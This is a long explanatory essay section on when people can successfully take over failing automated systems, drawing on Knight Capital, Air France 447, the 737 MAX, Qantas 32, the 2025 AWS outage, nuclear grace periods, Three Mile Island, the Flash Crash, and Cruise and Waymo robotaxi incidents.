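Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 2012 it updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

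The update reused a software flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that counted how many shares had been bought or sold, and they never tested Power Peg again. Without that count, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

In the last days of July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight's written procedures did not require a check. The fault came to light on 1 August:

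1. **From 8:01 a.m.**, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of Knight staff. They named the order system and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.
2. **At 9:30 a.m.**, the market opened. Customer orders reached the eighth server with the reused flag and activated Power Peg, which sent out new orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts.
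3. **Over about 45 minutes**, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because orders on those servers then activated Power Peg too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

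Knight had no single deadline for responding, because its loss grew with every trade. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. E-mails containing the name of the faulty function had also given Knight an hour and a half of warning before the market opened.

### What delayed the diagnosis

The effect of **surprise** is clearest in Air France 447. The crew had been cruising on autopilot when an alarm sounded and they had to fly by hand. The BEA thinks the shock helps explain the first abrupt control movements, and says any crew would have been surprised. It has much more trouble explaining why the pilot kept pulling the nose up. He may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level, or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. Surprise explains a bad first few seconds better than it explains four minutes of confusion, and the SEC's findings don't suggest that it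 mattered much at Knight.

The crew of Air France 447 received conflicting signals. In the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, an altitude alert sounded for 34 seconds and drowned out much else. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. When the stall warning began, the bars indicated a slight climb. A pilot who followed them would have pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it.

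On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor produced several apparently separate problems. The crew that landed worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser. Only the last dealt with the stabiliser movement that was pushing the nose down. The Lion Air 610 crew asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed, which was a sensible response to the disagreeing displays but did nothing about MCAS.

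**Hidden automation states** made it harder to connect the signals with their cause. The A330's computers had detected the inconsistent speeds and switched to a backup control mode that no longer prevented a stall. The central display listed some of the consequences, including the change of mode, but not that the speed measurements were unreliable. The pilot flying may not have realised that the stall protection was gone. If he still believed the aircraft could not stall, the stall warning would have seemed false.

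With MCAS, the pilots had even less information, since they didn't know it existed before the first crash. At Knight, one part of the system had recorded the customer orders as complete, but this information never reached the part sending out new orders. The staff could see the position growing, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account also held trades from other sources.

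**A wrong first diagnosis** can waste time and lead people to change the system they are trying to understand. Staff at Knight, for example, removed the new code, presumably because it was the most recent change. Suspecting the latest change is usually sensible, and the new code was involved, but the fault was on the server that lacked it.

On Air France 447, the pilot flying seems to have thought at times that the aircraft was going too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous stall warning began, he said he had the impression that they "have speed". He then cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the air brakes. The aircraft was shaking, which pilots had learned to associate with both excessive speed and a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. His colleague switched the right-hand display to another source of airspeed data just as the original source was about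 to recover, which kept the wrong reading on the screen for longer.

Pilots can't say everything they think, so the BEA's account of what these two believed is partly guesswork. The evidence that system states were hidden from pilots is firmer, because investigators can check what the displays showed.

### Would more time have been enough?

Extra minutes would probably not have saved Air France 447 once it had stalled. The crew had more than three minutes after their speed displays recovered, but they understood less as time went on. The BEA describes a loop in which the pilots' failure to understand the situation damaged their cooperation, which made the situation even harder to understand.

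Extra time would have helped the crew much more before the stall. In the backup mode, the aircraft would roughly hold level flight without any pull on the stick, and mainly needed gentle corrections to keep the wings level. The engines were set slightly too low to maintain speed, so the crew could not have left the aircraft alone indefinitely, but small, calm inputs would have given them time to think. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before, and the BEA found that they too failed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre and tended to dismiss the stall warning. None of those known events involved a serious departure from the flight path.

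This weakens the claim that a person must understand a fault in time. The earlier crews got through the fault without following the prescribed diagnosis because they didn't destabilise the aircraft in the meantime. The Lion Air captain whose flight landed needed to see that the stabiliser was moving by itself and that the cutout switches stopped it, but he didn't need to know about MCAS.

But an incomplete diagnosis can leave the next crew in danger. After landing, the captain told an engineer about a warning light and the disagreeing speeds and altitudes. The aircraft took off again with the same sensor fault and crashed.

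The crew of Lion Air 610 had roughly eight minutes after the first unwanted stabiliser movements, which was more than enough to operate two switches. More time would have helped only if they had stopped treating each movement separately. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302, however, apparently found the switches quickly, and more height or time might have allowed them to correct the stabiliser by hand.

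Knight's losses grew the longer the trading continued. Staff could have disconnected the order system to stop the trading before they knew the cause. Unlike a pilot in flight, they could have stopped safely, although doing so would have interrupted service to Knight's customers.

### Would training have been enough?

The Air France co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed, but not at high altitude. In their most recent session, the airspeed readings disagreed, but the display showed none of the messages that filled it on the real flight. They had experienced stalls only in early training, at low altitude, when they knew one was coming. At cruising altitude, where the air is thin, the margin before a stall is much smaller.

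Training could therefore have resembled the event much more closely. The BEA asked European regulators to require regular practice in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also wanted simulator exercises to include surprise. Such training is probably the best way to improve pilots' reactions in the first few seconds, before they have read any message.

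The BEA says a simulator can't reproduce every combination of messages that might accompany a loss of airspeed. Pilots who already know the exercise also can't be surprised by it. Ideally, the crew would have linked "the speeds are wrong" to a procedure without first explaining every other alarm, as nuclear operators do with symptom-based procedures.

The second 737 MAX crash is a partial test of better instructions. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the aircraft's manual. The revised procedure described the repeated nose-down movements that a bad sensor could cause, and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches after only two of these movements. The instructions may have helped them to get that far, although the NTSB does not say so. Knowing the right step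 was not enough, because the first movements had already left the aircraft badly out of trim and hard to control. It also seems that the switches did not stay off.

Knight had no procedure to guide its staff through a serious incident or to halt the order system when it malfunctioned. A simple rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have removed most of the need for a diagnosis. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case. According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement actions, the settlement also involved an independent compliance consultant.

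### Would better displays have been enough?

Many of the BEA's 41 recommendations concern what a crew can see and hear. It asked regulators to consider:

- a specific warning when the computers detect a problem such as inconsistent airspeeds;
- an instrument that shows the angle of attack directly;
- a visual stall warning to go with the sound;
- changes to the flight director, so that it cannot call for a climb during a stall warning;
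- a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

These changes address real gaps, because the aircraft's computers already held much of the information the pilots lacked. A message naming the unreliable-airspeed procedure would have been especially useful, since both co-pilots had already noticed that the speeds were wrong. But it would have appeared after the first pull on the stick, and pilots have to believe a warning before they act on it. The NTSB reported that by February 2019 the recommendation for a specific warning had been closed, with the response rated only "partially adequate".

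After reviewing the 737 MAX, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for systems that help pilots identify the most important action when several alerts sound together, and then require such systems on airliners. When one sensor has failed, a single instruction helps pilots much more than a list of four symptoms. But engineers can write that instruction only if they have foreseen the failure. Boeing had foreseen an unwanted MCAS movement, but had not worked out what else the same faulty sensor would do.

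Knight's main risk display did not show each account's limit or sound an alarm when a limit was exceeded, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted positions built up on 1 August had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totaled about $6.65 billion. At an even pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second.

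No one could have reacted that fast. But if a clear alarm had led an employee to disconnect the system after one minute, Knight would have had about $150 million of unwanted positions, at the same even pace, and would have lost closer to $10 million than to $460 million. A person with a good alarm and permission to stop the system could have prevented most of the damage, though an automatic limit would have prevented more. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, and exchanges can pause trading in a stock, but nothing linked this account's limit to the order system.

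The investigators also questioned whether designers should count on a quick diagnosis. The BEA criticised a safety model that always assumes a crew can first steady the aircraft and then quickly identify the fault. A crew that can't steady the aircraft may lose the chance to identify the fault. The NTSB wanted Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to reassess every case in which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unexpected control movement. The manufacturers were to consider all the alerts that might occur, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

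After the Air France crash, test pilots from the European regulator tested the effect of several blocked pitot probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the earlier rating of "major". Boeing gave the same rating to an unwanted MCAS movement. Test pilots who know which failure they are evaluating can show that the aircraft remains controllable, but not how long an airline crew would take to recognise the failure at night with other alarms sounding.

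## When does human takeover work?

People have brought complicated failures under control when they had an hour or more to work on them. One of the best-documented cases is Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board. An engine burst a few minutes after take-off, but everyone survived.

### Qantas 32

*In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes the flight. The aircraft was climbing through 7,000 feet when the pilots heard two loud bangs. An oil fire had separated a turbine disc from its shaft, and the disc had sped up until it broke apart. Fragments tore through the left wing, punctured a fuel tank and damaged about 650 wires. The aircraft lost some of its hydraulics, electrical power, brakes and flight controls, and the three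 remaining engines no longer responded normally to their controls.

The captain immediately set the autopilot to hold altitude and heading. The automatic throttle had stopped working, so he reduced thrust by hand. The first officer then began to work through the messages on the central display, which ranks faults by urgency and lists the steps for each. The pilots considered returning to the airport at once, but the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle nearby while they dealt with the messages. They told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50.

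Some of the messages were hard to believe. All the damage seemed to be on the left, but the display showed a fault in a hydraulic system powered by the two engines on the right. The pilots wondered whether the monitoring system itself had failed. They called up more detail on the engines and hydraulics, discussed it for some time, and decided to trust the display. Airbus later confirmed that every message had matched a real condition.

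The pilots did not carry out every step shown on the display. They stopped transferring fuel between tanks because they couldn't tell which parts of the fuel system were intact. The second officer walked into the cabin to look at the wing and saw fuel streaming from it.

The pilots needed two attempts to work out whether the runway was long enough. The landing software first added a safety margin for each of nine failed systems and gave no result. When the pilots entered the aircraft's actual weight, the software calculated that they would stop with 100 metres to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled before leaving the holding pattern, and again each time they changed its configuration for landing. They touched down about 1 hour and 45 minutes after the engine burst and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

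Five pilots were in the cockpit of an aircraft designed for two. Besides the captain and first officer, there was a relief pilot, a captain training to assess other pilots, and another captain supervising him. Together they had more than 72,000 hours of flying experience. Nobody tested the response with a crew of two, but the ATSB thinks the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without the others, although they might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks.

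The crew also had the autopilot to fly the aircraft while they dealt with the messages. The captain flew by hand only during handling checks and at the end of the approach. Airbus later reproduced the damage in a simulator and found that it had only a minor effect on handling, even with the fuel unevenly distributed. Qantas 32 is therefore good evidence that people can diagnose a complicated failure while a machine keeps the system stable, but much weaker evidence that they could have done so while struggling to keep the aircraft in the air.

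### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, also had to repair a failure by hand, but in their case the harm began at once. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the incident at its data centres in northern Virginia.

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates the name of a service into the numerical addresses of computers. AWS updated these records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. On the night of 19 October, two of the Enactors got in each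 other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then ran into unusual delays as it updated the records one by one.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every record.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
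4. The fast Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come back into use.

This removed every address from DynamoDB's main record. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation could not repair the error it had caused. Programmers call this kind of fault a *race condition* because the result depends on the order in which separate processes finish.

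| Pacific time | Time since the failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 0 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear and new connections fail. |
| 12:38 a.m. | 50 min | Engineers trace the outage to the DNS records. |
| 1:15 a.m. | 1 h 27 min | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools needed for the recovery. |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | The DNS records are complete again. Customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes, but the system that manages AWS's servers does not recover. |
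| 4:14 a.m. | 4 h 26 min | Engineers limit the work reaching the server manager and start to restart parts of it. |
| 5:28 a.m. | 5 h 40 min | The server manager works again, but a backlog of network settings soon delays connections to new servers. |
| 10:36 a.m. | 10 h 48 min | Engineers have cleared the backlog. |
| 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min | The service that rents out servers is back to normal. |

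The server manager took longer to recover than DynamoDB. The manager holds a *lease* on each physical server, a temporary record that the server is under its control, and has to check in with each server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and the manager stopped making progress.

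AWS had no established procedure for this situation. The engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to cause further problems, and found one that worked after 1 hour and 49 minutes. It then took another 1 hour and 14 minutes to restore all the leases. Their work fits Rasmussen's description of knowledge-based reasoning. They had time for it partly because servers that were already running kept running.

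The automation caused more trouble later in the morning, when a system that checks the health of machines began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. It wrongly marked working equipment as failed and took it out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36. Much of the recovery that day involved slowing down or switching off automated processes.

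The engineers could not have prevented the outage, because customers lost access as soon as the addresses disappeared. They did shorten it, so the takeover succeeded only in a limited sense. The times come from AWS's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in seeming competent. But it is unlikely to have falsely reported that it had no recovery procedure.

### Grace periods in nuclear plants

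Nuclear engineers plan for diagnosis to be slow. A *grace period* is the time after a fault during which a plant stays safe with no action by its operators. For faults designers have planned for, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a grace period of about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, explains that designers should not rely on human action during this time, even if a crew would probably respond sooner. Western European regulators have a similar rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives example grace periods of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

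The figure doesn't come from measurements of how long operators need. ONR bases it on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are under stress and face many alarms that they don't yet understand. The rule in effect adds a minimum to the time-budget test:

*(30 minutes, or the time to notice, diagnose and plan if that is longer) + time to act < time budget.*

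Suppose operators must start a pump within 45 minutes of an alarm. A real crew would take 10 minutes to work out what is wrong and 10 minutes to start the pump, but the designers have to assume 40 minutes in total, so the design passes the test. With a 35-minute deadline, it would fail even though the crew would probably succeed. The designers would then have to automate the pump or make a strong case for an exception.

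ONR accepts that some tasks are simple enough for a faster response. For example, a crane driver is already at the controls when an alarm sounds, and the right response is always to stop. ONR advises its inspectors to treat claims about early human action with considerable caution in accidents more severe than the designers planned for, where operators have little experience beyond exercises.

The convention reflects what experienced regulators are prepared to assume, but it isn't evidence that operators succeed after the 30 minutes. ONR warns that time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the most important one.

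Some newer reactors have a much longer grace period. The AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor designed by Westinghouse, has *passive* safety systems, which rely on gravity, compressed gas and the natural circulation of water instead of pumps and diesel generators. According to NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, these should work for 72 hours without operators or outside help. After that, pumps and other active equipment may have to refill the passive systems or take over the cooling. A company that wants to build an AP1000 must plan what its staff will do after the 72 hours, as NRC's *Conduct of Operations* explains.

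When the NRC (2006) certified the AP1000 design, it received an objection that the reactor relied too heavily on passive systems. The NRC disagreed and pointed to tests it had required to check that the systems would perform as predicted. The 72 hours is still a design claim supported by tests and analysis, and operators must still act afterwards. But three days is long enough to bring in specialists, fetch equipment and correct a wrong first diagnosis, none of which a driver with 10 seconds can do.

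### Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, also had time to act, but some of their actions made the accident worse. Only pressure kept the reactor's cooling water liquid, because the water was far above its normal boiling point. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) describes the *pressurizer*, a tank of water and steam that kept the pressure steady. Operators learned to watch its water level because a high level normally meant the reactor had enough water.

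On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened to release excess pressure and then stuck open. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only whether the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

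The plant responded correctly at first. Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor's cooling system. But as the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, which filled while the reactor was losing water. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The NRC explains that one had seemed unnecessary because the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation. The operators concluded that there was too much water and sharply reduced the emergency flow. Water no longer covered the core, which overheated and partly melted.

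NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident* calls the event the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, although it led to no deaths or injuries. It would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission agreed, but did not accept that "operator error" was the fundamental cause. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve didn't mention that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a backup valve. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and operators said that a maintenance tag had covered one of the lights for the emergency water supply. BTW Media notes that the operators had performed above the national average in the licensing process.

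British guidance now addresses this kind of mistake. ONR expects operators to be able to start a safety system by hand, but not to be able to disable a working one during the grace period while the plant's protection signal for it is still active. Such a lock would probably have kept the water flowing at Three Mile Island.

Locking operators out of an automated system is dangerous if the sensor data it relies on is wrong. On the 737 MAX, the pilots' best hope was to switch off the system that was acting on a wrong signal. Designers should therefore lock operators out only when there is good reason to trust the sensors more than the operators, for instance because several independent instruments have to agree.

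### Rescues that nobody hears about

The same type of fault had occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. In *A Little Background*, Devanney describes how the relief valve stuck open and the operators assumed it had closed. About three minutes in, the emergency pumps started, and the water level in the pressurizer rose quickly. The operators interrupted the emergency flow, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. But the Davis-Besse operators then closed the backup valve, and the core suffered no damage.

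The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, so its operators had more room for error than those at Three Mile Island. Even so, the event showed that crews could misread the pressurizer. Davis-Besse is far less well known because its operators' intervention left little visible damage.

The public record of human takeovers tends to leave out successes. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has a broad and significant effect on customers, so if an engineer repairs a DNS record before customers notice, the public will probably never hear of it. The Lion Air crew who landed their 737 MAX safely are known mainly because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

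An example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 takeovers succeed and 10 fail, and investigators publish a report on every failure but only 1% of the successes. The public record then contains 10 successes and 10 failures, which suggests a success rate of 50% when the true rate is 99%.

The same record could also come from a system in which takeovers fail half the time and investigators report failures and successes equally often. The reports alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. Someone has to count every time a person needed to take over, including the uneventful times.

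The bias can also make people look better than they are. A dramatic rescue such as Qantas 32 attracts far more attention than a clumsy takeover that did no harm. Cases where a person interfered with working automation and avoided harm only by luck usually aren't recorded either.

### What the successes have in common

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that in the successes, the system stayed stable while people were thinking. The A380 circled on autopilot, and the fault in AWS's server management system did not affect most of the running servers. Operators of an AP1000 would likewise depend on passive cooling to keep the reactor stable.

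People can sometimes create this stability themselves. The Qantas captain selected altitude and heading hold before he knew what had happened, an example of the practised response that Bainbridge recommended for buying time. On Air France 447, the pilot's first control movements made the aircraft less stable.

People also need **accurate displays**, as Three Mile Island shows, but no display is right about everything. The Qantas pilots never got confirmation that their fire extinguishers had discharged. After landing, they switched off an engine but it kept running, which they learned from the fire commander, who could see it from outside. The crew coped with these gaps because they could check the aircraft's condition in other ways. At Three Mile Island, other instruments gave clues that the valve was open, but the operators had no direct way to check the water level that mattered most.

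The evidence that takeovers need **several skilled people** is less convincing. The extra pilots on Qantas 32 inspected the damage, spoke to passengers and helped to calculate the landing distance, while AWS could call in teams of engineers. Such help saves time and lets the people at the controls concentrate, and it is most valuable when the extra people can see something the others cannot. But the ATSB thinks two pilots would have coped, and at Three Mile Island a qualified crew shared the same false belief.

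Finally, the successful crews mostly chose **reversible actions**. AWS's engineers could lift their limits gradually as the systems recovered, and they turned automatic removal of load-balancing equipment back on in the afternoon. The Qantas pilots tested their landing configuration in the air, where they could still change it, before committing to land.

The operators at Three Mile Island turned down the flow of emergency water and could have turned it back up at any time in the first hour. The Davis-Besse crew recovered from a similar mistake. But people rarely undo an action that seems to be working. The pressurizer at Three Mile Island was nearly full, so the operators had no obvious reason to add more water.

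## Can the system stop itself safely?

The people who brought complicated failures under control mostly had a system that stayed stable while they worked. A safe halt is meant to create that stability automatically. The machine detects a problem and stops, and people look for the cause afterwards. Knight Capital's staff could have done that if an automatic limit had disconnected their order system.

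But some systems have nowhere safe to stop, and a machine that misreads its surroundings can injure someone while moving to a safe place.

### What makes a halt safe?

A system can stop itself safely if it has a stable state to stop in, can still reach that state after the fault, and does little harm while it stays there.

A car can usually meet these conditions at the roadside. Once it has parked, it needs no power or control to stay where it is. To get there, it needs brakes, steering and enough working sensors to find a gap in the traffic. A car that can't change lanes may have to stop where it is, which is dangerous on a fast road. Suppose a driver comes up behind it at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 163 metres to stop:

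*36.1 × 1.5 + 36.1² / (2 × 6) ≈ 54 + 109 = 163 metres*

Dipped headlights light up much less road than that.

An aircraft can't stop in flight, because its wings produce lift only while they move through the air. An autopilot can keep it circling, but only until the fuel runs out. The aircraft has to land to stop safely, and the damaged Qantas A380 needed 1 hour and 45 minutes and a long runway to do that.

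To stop safely, a walking robot should usually crouch or sit down before its power is cut. Its motors make constant small corrections to keep it upright, so it may fall over if it locks its joints or loses power. Engineers who design industrial machines distinguish between cutting the power at once, bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power, and stopping with the power still on. Cutting the power at once often suits a robot arm that is bolted to the floor and has brakes in its joints. A walking robot needs its motors, battery and balance sensors to keep working while it lowers itself. If one of those parts is faulty, the robot may be unable to avoid a fall.

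*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use machine learning, points out that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes. A movement may no longer be suitable by the time the robot carries it out. This applies to stopping too, since a clear patch of floor may have a person standing on it a second later.

Other systems can stop quickly but are hard to keep safe afterward. Control rods can end the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of what it produces at full power. This heat melted part of the core at Three Mile Island after the reactor had shut itself down.

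When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes an earlier definition from SAE International, which gives the purpose as reducing crash risk. That definition sets no limit on how much risk may remain and leaves out other harms, such as blocking a fire engine. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous and described it as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

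Human and machine fallbacks also have different goals. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an online glossary of automated driving, defines the human response as taking over the driving and the machine's response as reaching a minimal risk condition. A person can therefore finish the trip, while the machine leaves a stopped car that somebody must eventually move.

A stop can also be temporary. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) contrasts an emergency stop, which ends a process, with an intervention after which the automation continues. In one example, a driver interrupts automatic parking while a group of preschool children walks past. An automatic pause is similar, except that the machine controls when it stops and resumes.

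### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event now called the Flash Crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of the early selling was in *E-mini futures*, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They trade electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

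1. **At 2:32 p.m.**, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute. It took no account of the price, or of how long the sale would take.
2. **Over the next few minutes**, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them again. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
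3. **Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27**, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading, but mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Few other buyers were left, and the price fell by 1.7% in these 15 seconds.
4. **At 2:45:28**, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in E-minis for five seconds.
5. **At 2:45:33**, trading resumed. The price stabilised and soon began to rise.

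The exchange had designed the pause to stop a chain reaction of sales. Many investors leave *stop orders*, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. When there are few buy orders, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software checked whether the waiting stop orders would move the price beyond a set range. If so, it suspended trading for a few seconds, during which traders could still submit and cancel orders.

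The pause met the conditions for a safe halt well. The exchange's computers were working normally, so they could stop trading at once. Five seconds without trading did most people no harm. The pause also did not depend on knowing why the price was falling, which mattered because investigators took nearly five months to publish their explanation.

The five-second pause probably helped by letting buy orders accumulate before the next trade. SEC and CFTC staff reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. It can't have worked by giving people time to diagnose the crash, because nobody could have done that in five seconds.

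The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while the price was rising, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. This makes it more plausible that the pause mattered, but the price had fallen so far that bargain hunters might have arrived within seconds anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare many pauses with similar falls in which trading continued.

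The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' value moments before. Some shares sold for a cent or less and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Other automatic pauses added to the disruption. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but those programs normally supplied many of the offers to buy and sell. When a lot of them stopped together, other investors had hardly anyone to trade with. Unlike the exchange's pause, which had stopped all trading in E-minis, these pauses removed some traders from a market that stayed open.

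A pause can even speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that suspended share trading for 15 minutes if a leading index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The market fell far enough to close on two of the first four trading days. Regulators withdrew the rule because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. Traders have much less reason to sell ahead of a five-second pause than ahead of one that may last until the next morning.

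### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for both companies, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) describes how the taxi braked, hit the woman at nearly 19 miles per hour and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet and reaching a little over 7 miles per hour before it stopped for good. She survived with serious injuries.

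Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after many kinds of collision, because a car stopped in the road may cause another crash. In November 2023 the company recalled the software in 950 cars after one such collision. According to the recall notice, the system had wrongly registered the crash as a side impact, so it made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

The car's sensors picked up some of the information it needed. A camera on its left side showed the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them. But it did not identify them as part of a person or keep track of them.

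The first stop required very little information, because a car that has hit something should nearly always brake. Moving again was safe only if nobody was under the car or in its way. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. No experiment tested this, but it is hard to imagine a careful driver driving on without checking after a woman had disappeared in front of the bonnet.

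A remote worker would have had little chance to intervene. At 7 miles per hour, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, so the dragging can't have lasted long, even allowing for the time the car took to speed up. A person could have helped only if the car had needed approval before moving.

Cruise and General Motors paid for the investigation, but it has some credibility because its main finding embarrassed them and agreed with the regulators' account. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also found that the taxi had stopped and then dragged the woman while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had left out the dragging.

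Cruise estimated that, without the software change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove a million miles a week would therefore have had one every 10 to 100 weeks. The range is very wide, as expected from an estimate based on a single event, but it shows why ordinary testing might never have revealed the fault.

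After the Cruise crash, the car moved because its software had detected no reason to stay still. Keeping a car still after any collision until a person has checked it would have prevented the dragging, but on a motorway it would leave passengers exposed to the traffic behind them. A better rule would be to let the car move only when its sensors give positive evidence that the space around and under it is clear.

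### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that these backed up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and had its cars pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves.

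Waymo's remote assistants answer questions and suggest what the car should do, but the car controls its own movements. In February 2026, the company told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for roughly every 43 cars. This average includes cars that are parked or charging, and it doesn't show how many assistants were available to San Francisco on the night of the power cut.

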